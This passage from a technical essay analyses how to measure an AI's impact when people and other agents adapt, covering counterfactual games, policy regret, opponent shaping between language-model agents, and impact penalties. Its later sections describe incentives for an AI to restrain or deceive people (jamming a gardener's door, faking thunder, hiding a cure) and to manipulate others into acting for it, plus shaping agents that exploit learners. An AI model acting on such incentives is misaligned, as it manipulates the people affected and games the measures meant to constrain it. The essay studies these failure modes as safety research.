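In the second row, the lottery leaves the worker 0.25 worse off if the firm's rule stays fixed and 0.25 better off if the firm adapts. We can divide its total effect into a direct loss of 0.25 and a gain of 0.5 from the firm's response. In the third row, the lottery also harms her under one counterfactual and helps her under the other. An analyst who reports one figure without saying which counterfactual it belongs to may get even the direction of the impact wrong.

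When attendance is forced, by contrast, the firm's adaptation never hurts the worker and can raise her payoff by as much as 5. She gets 3.5 if the firm knows attendance is forced and adapts, and between −1.5 and 3.5 if its rule stays fixed.

### More than one answer

Some of the ranges in the table come from behaviour that nobody has observed. When no one goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate. Its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff, so the equilibrium is compatible with hiring all of them or none. Once the lottery produces graduates, the worker's payoff depends on that rule. More data from before the lottery wouldn't help, because they contain no graduates. An AI that puts people in unfamiliar situations creates the same difficulty, because even "they keep their current policies" has no definite meaning if those policies have never had to cover such a situation.

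The adapted-policy answer to the lottery is a single number if we ask what introducing the lottery would do, but not if it is already running and we ask what its impact has been. We then have to compare the worker's 4.25 with her payoff in a world without the lottery, where she might get 5, 4 or 3.5, so the impact is −0.75, 0.25 or 0.75. Measuring the impact of a deployed AI means asking the second question, because the AI is already running and we have to imagine the world without it.

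Knowing what people did before the lottery would help if they would have kept doing it without it. Hammond and colleagues discuss two ways to use such evidence in counterfactuals. The simpler way is to work out every decision rule again, without treating the actual equilibrium as evidence about the imagined one. The other is to keep every rule that the change can't affect. They mostly use the simpler way, but concede that it can discard useful information. But keeping the unaffected rules wouldn't determine the lottery's impact, because the firm's rule depends on the worker's and so has to change with it.

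Their case study of UK home insurance shows how much can depend on this. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more when they renewed, and the regulator proposed to ban the practice. The model has two insurers, and 72% of customers are willing to switch at a cost of £38, while the rest never switch. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After the ban, one charges everyone £288 and the other £250, because each would rather keep its price high for people who never leave than compete for those who might. The average customer's benefit from insurance, net of costs, falls from £52 to about £23, although the regulator had expected customers to gain. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both insurers charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72.

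The ban's effect on how many people switch is much less certain. Some customers are indifferent between staying and switching, so the model has several equilibria. The share who switch may be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, and 0% or 43.2% after it. Hammond and colleagues weight the equilibria equally and report a fall from 36% to 21.6%. Without those weights, the possible changes range from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2. They describe the model as highly simplified, but more realistic payoffs wouldn't necessarily leave only one equilibrium.

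### Slow and imperfect adaptation

Best response is a strong assumption because each agent has to know the others' rules, work out the best reply, and switch to it. Hammond and colleagues note that their rationality relations can also describe less careful agents, such as a firm that accepts any rule within a small amount ε of the best.

Even a small ε can leave it unclear whether the lottery helped the worker. Under the lottery, hiring an applicant is worth 0.5 to the firm on average, and rejecting her is worth −0.5, so each rejection lowers the firm's payoff by 1. If the firm tolerates an average loss of ε = 0.1 per applicant, it may reject up to 10% of them. Each rejection lowers the worker's payoff by 5, so her average payoff can be anywhere from 3.75 to 4.25. If she got 4 before the lottery, she could now be better or worse off.

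When other agents learn slowly, the fixed-policy and adapted-policy figures both miss the years of adjustment. Suppose everyone used to go to university, and the firm hired no one without a degree. Once the lottery starts, the firm moves its hiring rate for people without degrees halfway towards 100% each year, so the rate is 0% in the first year, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. The average worker got 3.5 before the lottery, and gets 1.75 in the first year, 3 in the second, 3.625 in the third and eventually close to 4.25. Workers lose for two years and gain from the third, but their total gains don't outweigh their losses until the seventh. The fixed-policy figure describes the first year and the adapted-policy figure describes the distant future, so an analyst who cares about the years between also needs to know how fast the firm learns.

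The firm might also never learn. As long as it rejects everyone without a degree, it can't find out how well they would have worked. The graduates it hires give it no clue either, because half of them are hard-working, as before. Unless somebody tells the firm about the lottery, it could keep its old rule forever. The worker would then keep getting 1.75, and the outcome described by the adapted-policy counterfactual would never happen.

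Lucas expected most adaptation to be slow, which is why models that failed at comparing policies could still forecast a few months ahead. But in one of his examples, the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge and people immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income, because they know their income will recover. He also warned that waiting doesn't always reduce forecast error. If the government gives people an extra payment that grows every year, a forecast based on their old habits can stay wrong by a constant percentage forever.

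### When only some agents know

Hammond and colleagues assume that either every agent can adapt to a change or none can. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, drop this assumption and let each agent see a different set of changes. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm may have a hiring quota it hasn't told her about.

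The method arranges the changes in stages. At each stage, the analyst works out an equilibrium given the changes so far, fixes the policies of the agents who won't see any later changes, and then makes the next set of changes. When there are several equilibria, the procedure picks one at random, so a single run may not show how widely the answers can vary. It is also generally too slow for large games.

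Their example is the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both cooperate with each other and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Both therefore defect, for a total of four years. Now suppose the authorities decide to let both go free if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, one with both cooperating and one with both defecting. If she chooses between them at random while Bob defects as before, the total is five years half the time and four years otherwise, or 4.5 on average, so the apparently generous change has made things worse. If neither knew, the total would stay at four, and if both knew, it would be zero or four.

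A second example concerns an agent that commits itself to an action in advance. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower plays, so the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues say the leader then gets 2, but by the payoffs in their example the leader gets 1. Similarly, the impact of an AI's policy can depend on whether its developer has published it.

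Mishra and colleagues prove that every change to a causal game can be built from four basic ones: setting an ordinary variable, setting an added variable, inserting a new ordinary variable and removing an existing one. This helps separate two cases for the warehouse robot that blocks the aisle even when switched off. Leaving the robot idle corresponds to setting its action to "do nothing", while never having bought it corresponds to removing its variables from the game.

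### Which systems adapt

All of this assumes that we know which parts of the world have decision rules that can change. Kenton and colleagues propose to find out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge different prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

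The test has to give the system time to learn. To change an added variable, the experimenter keeps the change in place over many rounds and observes behaviour once learning has settled. To change an ordinary variable, she intervenes in a single round after learning has settled. Running both experiments on the same system gives the adapted-policy and fixed-policy answers without assuming an equilibrium. This works for software that can be run thousands of times but would be hard to do with a national job market.

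A further experiment shows what the agent's goal is. In the mouse example, the mouse changes its policy if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter then makes the chance of getting cheese the same on every square, the mouse stops caring about the ice, which shows that it cared where it ended up only because of the cheese.

Like a thermostat, a program that a company has trained and then frozen usually fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with the process that made it. In the university example, the hiring system's rule therefore stays fixed until the firm retrains it, and the adapted-policy counterfactual applies from then on.

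The test can also reveal influence that an ordinary causal diagram doesn't show. One proposal for making recommenders safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that they would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which partly reflect how recommendations changed people's minds. If people responded differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender is still influencing users in a goal-directed way.

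The procedure assumes that agents give best responses, so it may miss a slow learner if the experiment ends too soon. It can also miss an agent that affects its own payoff only by changing how another agent behaves. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, while the second agent's choice affects both payoffs. The first agent can change its own payoff by changing the second's policy, but their procedure does not identify the first as an agent because it assumes that no agent plans to exploit another's adaptation.

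## Repeated interaction between learners

Agents that interact repeatedly keep adapting to each other, so the data one agent collects may describe policies the others have already stopped using. A lottery or a ban, by contrast, is a single change that other agents can finish adapting to.

Suppose a robot and a worker meet every day in a narrow aisle. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block the aisle. The worker keeps left 90% of the time. A blockage then happens 10% of the time if the robot keeps left and 90% of the time if it keeps right, so switching from left to right raises the chance of a blockage by 0.8. A month later, the aisle hasn't changed, but the worker keeps left only 20% of the time, so the same switch lowers the chance by 0.6. A robot that relies on last month's data gets even the direction of its effect wrong.

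The transition probabilities that the robot observes depend on the worker's policy, so they change as he learns. This is called non-stationarity. With more agents, the probabilities are averages over every combination of the others' actions, and they change whenever any of the others learns. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the usual guarantees for a single learning agent assume constant probabilities. These guarantees still hold if the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones, but not if the other agents learn.

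The survey sorts the ways of coping into five groups. They differ in how they would handle, for example, an opponent (the field's word for any other agent, friendly or not) that cooperates in 25 of the first 100 rounds of a game and in every round after that.

- Ignore the learning. A method known as fictitious play counts all the opponent's past actions and assumes that their probabilities are constant. After another 50 rounds, it estimates that the opponent cooperates half the time, because it has seen 75 cooperative moves in 150 rounds.
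- Forget old data. An agent that counts only the last 20 rounds correctly estimates 100%, though a short memory also makes it more sensitive to chance.
- Prepare for particular opponents. The agent starts with a list of strategies and works out which one it is facing. It does badly against a strategy that isn't on the list.
- Learn a model of the opponent. The agent builds its own list, notices when the opponent switches, and reuses an old model if the opponent goes back to an old strategy. These methods don't allow for an opponent that reasons about the agent.
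- Model the opponent's reasoning. The agent assumes that the opponent is trying to predict it, and chooses the best reply to that. The calculation can be expensive, and somebody has to specify the simplest level of behaviour in advance.

An agent can answer a fixed-policy question with a good estimate of the opponent's current policy, but to answer an adapted-policy question it also has to know how the opponent's experience determines its policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues represent this as a function from what the opponent has observed to its policy, similar to the σ in Behdin and colleagues' definition of a learning agent.

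### External regret and policy regret

An agent's regret is how much it lost by not acting differently. Like an impact penalty, it needs a comparison world, and the two main definitions disagree about how the opponent behaves there. Let a₁, a₂, … be the agent's actions over N rounds. Let uₜ be its payoff in round t, which can depend on all its actions up to then because the opponent responds to them. External regret is

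R = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this loses its meaning when the opponent adapts, and propose policy regret instead:

P = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

Both formulas compare the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by playing one action *a* throughout. External regret leaves the agent's earlier actions in place, so the opponent still responds to what the agent actually did. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so the opponent responds as it would have if the agent had always played *a*.

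In this example, an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and always defects. Its opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Agent's total | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always defects (what happened) | 104 | 99 |
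| Agent always cooperates, opponent's moves fixed | 3 | 498 |
| Agent always cooperates, opponent responds | 300 | 300 |

The agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Its external regret is zero, because cooperating against the same moves would have earned only 3 in total. Its policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

The harm to the opponent depends on the same choice. Compared with always cooperating, the agent reduced the opponent's payoff by 498 − 99 = 399 if the opponent's moves are held fixed, and by 300 − 99 = 201 if the opponent responds. In the comparison that gives 399, the opponent retaliates 99 times against an agent that never defected, and earns 5 each time. A real tit-for-tat player can't earn more than 300 in this game.

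External regret resembles a sum of stepwise inaction penalties, because each term changes only the latest action. The regret of 399 is 3 from the first round plus 4 from each of the other 99. This sum is larger than the whole effect, as it was for the warehouse worker, whose four daily penalties came to 1.2.

The figure of 201 assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed at tit-for-tat. External regret assumes even more, because it holds the opponent's actions fixed. An opponent that learns would give a different figure. Suppose that 50 rounds of unconditional cooperation would have taught the opponent that it could safely defect from then on. The opponent would have earned 50 × 3 + 50 × 5 = 400, which puts the harm at 301, and the agent would have earned only 150.

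The definition of regret also affects what an agent learns to do. Against tit-for-tat, every cooperative move earns at least 1 less than defecting would have earned against the same reply, so an agent can keep its external regret low only by cooperating rarely. It then earns about 1 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating, so its policy regret is high. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove more generally in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that an agent cannot keep both kinds of regret low against some opponents.

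They also find no conflict when both players use methods with low external regret and a change in the last few rounds would hardly alter what either does next. Both players then also have low policy regret over a short memory. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because a single different move by its opponent reverses its next move. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that the condition excludes much of what makes an opponent adaptive. They note that two players who minimize external regret end up defecting and get a third of the payoff they would get from cooperating.

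An agent can even lower its external regret by making its alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe an agent that finds an action after which the opponent always imposes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the agent does in that round. Repeating that action keeps the agent's regret low, because no alternative would have helped in any later round. An impact measure that compares actions one step at a time can miss lasting effects in a similar way. After a shop has driven a customer away for good, such a measure would record no further impact on her, because nothing the shop does then makes a difference to her.

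### Learning a response by trial

To know its policy regret, an agent has to know how the opponent would have responded to a history that never happened, and it may not be able to learn this by trying other actions. Suppose the agent's first action is y with probability p > 0. Arora and colleagues construct an opponent that imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The agent's expected loss over N rounds is p(N − 1), while repeating any other action would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows linearly with N. External regret is zero, because from the second round on, every action leads to the same loss. Every agent has some first action it might take, so an opponent like this exists for every agent.

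The result depends on the opponent having unlimited memory. If the payoff in each round depends only on the agent's current action and its previous m actions, the agent can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judge it by its average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, m is 1. In one-round trials, defecting after cooperating earns 5 and cooperating after defecting earns 0, so defection looks better. In ten-round trials, the same switches average 1.4 and 2.7, so cooperation correctly looks better. Four rounds are enough to get this ranking.

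Longer trials slow learning. If a method's external regret grows like √N, batching gives a policy regret that grows like N^(2/3). The agent then needs about 1,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times, to cut its average regret per round to a tenth.

In a stochastic game, where the agent's policy has to cover many states, bounding the opponent's memory isn't enough to keep policy regret low. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) let the opponent choose its policy for each episode in response to the agent's recent policies. Even if the opponent's rule never changes, the agent may have to try nearly every policy, because the response to one may reveal nothing about the response to another. With 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps per episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. They therefore also require consistency, meaning that the opponent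 responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret can then grow as slowly as √N.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same growth rate when each side sees only part of the state. The result assumes that a small change in how the agent's policy looks to the opponent causes only a proportionally small change in the opponent's response. The method also works for an opponent that never forgets completely, provided the influence of older episodes fades geometrically.

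The formulas above compare the agent only with constant actions. Against tit-for-tat, the best constant action earns 300, but cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting earns 302. Liu and colleagues instead use a measure that allows alternatives, including tit-for-tat, that change over time and react to what the opponent does. They prove that low regret is possible only if these alternatives don't change too quickly and neither the alternatives nor the opponent has perfect memory of the past.

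Limiting how many rounds the opponent remembers may not make the effect of early rounds fade, because the opponent's own moves can carry information forward. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but after a single defection it will defect in every later round. Liu and colleagues therefore require that, given the same recent rounds, the effect of earlier ones fades exponentially.

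These results imply two conditions for learning another party's response by trial. Each trial has to last longer than the effects of the previous one, and the other party has to learn in the same way throughout. The warehouse worker meets both conditions. If the robot leaves after a long stay, his probability of using the short aisle comes within 0.02 of its final value of 0.8 after five days. An average over the first ten days would still be too low, at 0.74, because it includes the days when he was adjusting. If a first encounter affects someone permanently, later trials with that person can't show how a different start would have gone. The experimenter needs a second, similar person or, for software, a copy saved before the first encounter.

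### Opponent shaping

An agent that can predict how another will learn can also choose its own policy for its effect on that learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

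V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step, and η is the step size. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent adds a term to its usual update:

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The last factor, the cross-derivative of the second agent's payoff, measures how much a small change in the first agent's policy alters the direction in which the second agent learns. The factor before it measures how much the first agent gains when the second agent's policy changes. The cross-derivative therefore measures the impact of small policy changes on learning, whether or not that impact benefits the first agent.

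For example, a buyer pays a supplier a price x for each of y units. A unit is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the supplier 1, so V₁ = (3 − x)y and V₂ = (x − 1)y. V₁ falls by y when the price rises by 1, so an ordinary buyer keeps cutting the price. Once the price is below 1, the supplier cuts deliveries until trade stops. The cross-derivative of V₂ is 1, so raising the price by 0.1 increases the supplier's next learning step by 0.1η. A LOLA buyer takes this into account and changes the price in proportion to −y + η(3 − x). At x = 1 and y = 1, that is −1 + 2η, so the buyer raises the price if η is more than 0.5.

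If the supplier learns more slowly than that, the LOLA buyer still cuts the price, because it looks only one step ahead. The original method also leaves out part of the derivative, which *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) keeps. With η = 1 and y = 1, the buyer stops at a price of 2 under the original rule, but with the full derivative it stops at 1.5, the price that maximizes its profit after the supplier's next step. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempt to shape it, which *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant" behaviour.

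Despite these faults, LOLA did well in early experiments. Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. An ordinary learner also gained 0.45 per round from being shaped by a LOLA agent, averaging −1.54 when paired with one and −1.99 when paired with another ordinary learner.

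The LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, which an outside observer usually can't do. In a harder game, where a pair of agents does better if each collects only coins of its own colour, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour.

A later method, M-FOS, learned to shape opponents without an explicit model of them (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted it to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, play repeated games, one as the learner and the other as the shaper. The learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total payoff across all of them. The shaper saw a tally of past outcomes but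 not the learner's parameters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each earned 1.00 per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, although the learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Learners that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of encouragement before the shaper could exploit them.

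The same method helped both sides in the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag gives the highest payoff but only works if both players do it. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 each per round, while a shaper and a learner each received 3.96. Being shaped therefore raised the learner's payoff by 2.66 per round, whereas it had lowered it by 0.90 in the other game. The experiments used one small model, choices between two actions, and no conversation, so they don't show how large these effects would be between current AI agents.

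*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning, without shaping, pushes several open models towards greedy play in social dilemmas. As a remedy, the paper proposes Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that also takes account of how good each action was for the other agent.

Language models can also adapt without changing their parameters, by using what happened earlier in the same episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained models against varied partners and found that the models learned to adapt this way. That made them vulnerable to extortion, but when both sides tried to shape each other, they learned to cooperate. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model with frozen parameters will keep the same policy.

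### Influence under current policies

A simpler way to measure one agent's effect on another is to ask how much its action changes what the other does next. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a score as an extra reward. For agent k's influence on agent j, the score is

c = D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, s) · p(ã | s) ].

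The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's next actions given k's actual action. The second averages these probabilities over the actions ã that k might have taken. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If j goes north with probability 0.9 when k moves and 0.1 when k stays still, and k does each half the time, the average is 0.5 and the score is about 0.37. If j ignores k's action, the score is zero.

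In two games where agents gather apples, agents with this reward earned more as a group than agents without it. In one case, the rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple. When it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple beyond its own field of view.

Both distributions in the score come from j's current policy, so the score measures j's reactions but not its learning. If the warehouse worker picks his route each morning before he sees where the robot is, the robot's action that day can't change his choice, and the robot's influence score is zero every day. Yet after four days, his probability of using the short aisle is 0.5625 lower than it would have been without the robot. Conversely, a taxi that makes a driver brake gets a high score even if she drives the same way as before the next day.

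A high score doesn't show whether the influence is good for the other agent. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this for influence through actions, but they consider messages safer because the listener learns only from its own reward and can ignore a message that doesn't help. In the prisoner's dilemma between language models, the learner also trained only on its own reward, yet the shaper led it to a worse result than it could have secured by itself, which gives some reason to doubt that messages are safer.

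Newer scores measure effects over more future steps. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several futures that differ only in one agent's current action, then measures how far its teammates' states diverge over the following steps. This detects delayed effects, such as stepping aside so that a teammate can reach a better position later. The method rewards an effect more when the team's prospects improve, so that agents don't gain by getting in each other's way. After the first step, though, all the simulated agents follow their current policies. To include learning, the simulation would have to update those policies in each simulated future, which would require a model of how each teammate learns.

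## Who is charged for another agent's response

Even with a perfect model of how other agents learn, the designer of an impact penalty would still have to decide how much of their behaviour to count against the AI. Suppose an AI pushes a vase within a man's reach, and he breaks it. He couldn't have broken it if the AI had left it alone, but nothing forced him to. The penalty gives the AI a bad incentive whether or not it covers the broken vase.

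### Clinginess and manipulation

The dilemma has five steps:

1. An impact penalty grows with the difference between the actual world and a baseline in which the AI does less.
2. People respond to what the AI does, so part of this difference comes about through their choices.
3. If the penalty covers that part, the AI can lower it by stopping people from responding. Researchers call such an AI clingy.
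4. If the penalty leaves that part out, the AI can cause any change for free by getting a person to make it.
5. A penalty that covers only some responses needs a rule for picking them out, and it is hard to find one that doesn't depend on a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates both incentives. A delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for a short route and 5 for a detour. A hedge blocks the short route, and cutting it down counts as a deviation of 8. If β is 1, cutting the hedge is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes the detour. But it could also persuade the gardener to cut the hedge, and the conversation counts as a deviation of only 1. That plan is worth 10 − 1 = 9 if the penalty leaves out the gardener's choice, and 10 − 1 − 8 = 1 if the penalty includes it.

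Now suppose the penalty does cover his choices, and the robot's noise on the detour would lead him to fence off the path, which counts as a deviation of 6. The detour is then worth −1. If the robot first jams his door, which counts as a deviation of 2, the detour is worth 3.

One reply is that restraining people is itself a large effect, so a penalty that covers reactions may discourage the AI from influencing people in the first place. If jamming the door counts as 7, the detour with the door jammed is worth −2, which is worse than the −1 for leaving him free to react, so the robot gains nothing by restraining him. This answers the fear that an AI would lock everyone up, but gentler kinds of restraint still incur little penalty, because the penalty falls whenever people do what they would have done without the robot. If the robot plays a recording of thunder to explain the noise, the gardener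 stays indoors, as he would have anyway, and the deviation is close to zero. An AI that discovers a cure for cancer could likewise keep its impact small by keeping it secret.

The baseline affects when these incentives arise. With the inaction baseline, the robot has a reason to stop the gardener even after it has made the noise. With the stepwise inaction baseline it doesn't, because by then the gardener reacts in both the actual future and the baseline future. If the designer adds inaction rollouts, the robot incurs a penalty for his reaction when it makes the noise. That discourages it from provoking people, but also gives it a reason to jam the door beforehand.

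Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but doesn't penalize the AI for manipulating people. The inaction baseline penalizes manipulation but encourages offsetting. A mixture of the two might do better, but any term that penalizes the robot for a lasting change in the gardener's behaviour also rewards it for changing him back.

People often excuse themselves for distant consequences because they couldn't foresee them. Someone who lights a forest fire seems more responsible than someone who persuades another person to light it, and much more responsible than someone whose careless remark indirectly leads to a fire. An AI that predicted everything would have no such excuse, because in all three cases it would know that the fire would happen only if it acted. The better an AI becomes at prediction, the less its designers can use ignorance to decide which effects to attribute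 to it.

### Counterfactuals for two agents

The iterative counterfactual is meant to charge an AI for its own effects but not for other people's choices. It builds on two simpler versions. Here M is the AI, H is the man, and ∅ means doing nothing. The set effects(π_H, π_M) contains everything that happens, at once or later, when H and M follow the policies π_H and π_M.

In the one-off case, each makes a single choice, and M pays for

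effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅).

If M presses a button that destroys a city, the destruction is only in the first set, so M pays for all of it.

In the stationary case, they take many turns, but earlier moves don't change which later moves are possible or what those moves do. H can now respond to what he has seen. Let π_H|M be what he does after watching M carry out its plan. M pays for

effects(π_H|M, π_M) − effects(π_H|M, ∅).

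In the comparison world, M does nothing, but H behaves as if M had acted. If M's behaviour leads H to press a harmful button of his own, he presses it in both worlds, so the harm doesn't count towards M's impact.

This fails for the vase, because H can break it only after M has pushed it. In the comparison world, H reaches for the vase but it isn't there, so the breakage is only in the first set and M is still charged for H's decision.

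The iterative version goes through M's plan one step at a time. For each step, it compares a world in which M stops just after that step with one in which M stops just before it, leaving H's later choices out of both. The push alone only moves the vase, and by the time H breaks it, both worlds include the push, so M isn't charged for the breakage. M is also charged only for effects that occur, at the same time, when it carries out its whole plan. Without this condition, M would be charged for a broken vase if it knocked one off the table and then caught it.

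The number of simulations grows with the number of steps, not the number of people. But M has to recognise every agent around it and predict each one exactly. The method also has to assume that nobody can corrupt H in order to remove clinginess. If M points a gun at H and orders him to break the vase, M is penalised for raising the gun but not for the broken vase.

The penalty for influencing a learner depends on whether the modeller treats the learning as part of the learner or part of the world. The warehouse robot stood in the short aisle for four days, and the worker's probability of using that aisle ended 0.5625 lower than it would have been. If his habit is part of him, each change of route is his own choice and the robot is not penalised for it. If his habit is part of the world, like the position of the vase, the robot changes it directly and receives a penalty of 0.30 a day, or 1.2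 in total. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that the stepwise baseline has the same difficulty when an AI builds a second AI, because the first can then do nothing while the second acts.

### The part that goes through others

Before deciding whom to charge, an analyst can try to measure how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* defines such a measure and applies it to treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts or overrides it.

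Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and we want to know what would have happened if it had recommended E. Suppose also that 30% of patients survive with C, 40% with E, and 90% with a third treatment. The clinician accepts C but always replaces E with the third treatment. Recommending E would therefore raise survival by 60 percentage points, although E itself is only 10 points better than C. To isolate the effect of the clinician's response, we can imagine that she sees E on her screen, but the patient gets C unless she overrides the recommendation. Survival is again 90%, so the whole gain comes from her response.

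With several rounds of treatment, the calculation needs three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would. The analyst records what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did. The analyst records what the AI does in later rounds.
3. The AI recommends C and then repeats its later actions from the second world, while the clinician repeats her actions from the first.

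The clinician-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in the third world minus its probability in the second.

The usual tool for such questions, a path-specific effect, compares only two worlds. It lets a change spread along some arrows of a causal diagram and blocks it along the others. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's advice but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. E might have made the patient critical and so caused the takeover. But if the analyst blocks the arrow from the recommendation to the patient, the patient's condition never changes, so the clinician never responds and her effect is zero. If the analyst unblocks that arrow, a clinician who never overrides anything can get a positive effect, because E's own benefit to the patient is counted as hers. The three-world method avoids both errors. It carries the first clinician's takeover into the third world,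 and it gives the second clinician zero because she does nothing in any of the worlds.

The experiment used a sepsis simulator with eight treatments. A run succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or went home earlier. The AI had learned from a slightly wrong model that overrated antibiotics and underrated vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The clinician was also a program, with an adjustable level of trust in the AI. The researchers collected 100 failed runs at each level of trust and found 9,197 single actions that, if changed, would have prevented the failure with a probability of at least 0.8.

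At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, a different recommendation would have saved the patient largely because the clinician would have acted differently. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, where the path-specific measure was still positive. The 40% figure covers only failures that one changed action would probably have prevented, so it could be much lower for ordinary recommendations.

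### What would have happened to this patient

These figures also rest on an assumption that data can't confirm. Suppose that out of 100 similar patients, 50 would die with C and 20 would die with E. One patient received C and died. If the 20 who would die with E are all among the 50 who would die with C, this patient had a 30/50, or 60%, chance of surviving with E. If none of them are, the chance is 100%. Both possibilities fit the same survival rates.

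*Agent-Specific Effects* settles this by assuming noise monotonicity. Each variable depends on its causes and on a hidden random number. The assumption is that the variable's possible values have a fixed order and that, for any given causes, a higher number never leads to an earlier value. For the patient, the number could represent robustness. Anyone robust enough to survive with C would then also survive with E, so the answer is 60%.

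Unlike death and survival, a set of eight treatments has no obvious order. The researchers tested how much the assumed order matters in a game where six agents move through a network and try to end up evenly spread. They could calculate the error because they knew the game's true causal model. Assuming a wrong order for the moves "up", "down" and "straight" could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the order did little harm. Small mistakes about the agents' policies also had little effect.

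In the sepsis simulator, the true order was unknown, but five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar trends. This makes the link between trust and the clinician's effect more credible, but it doesn't show that noise monotonicity holds, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any set of observed probabilities.

### Dividing the effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's whole effect into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through changes in the state. Let Y(a, b) be the expected outcome when the first action is a and everyone's later actions are those that would have followed b. The total effect of replacing C with E is then

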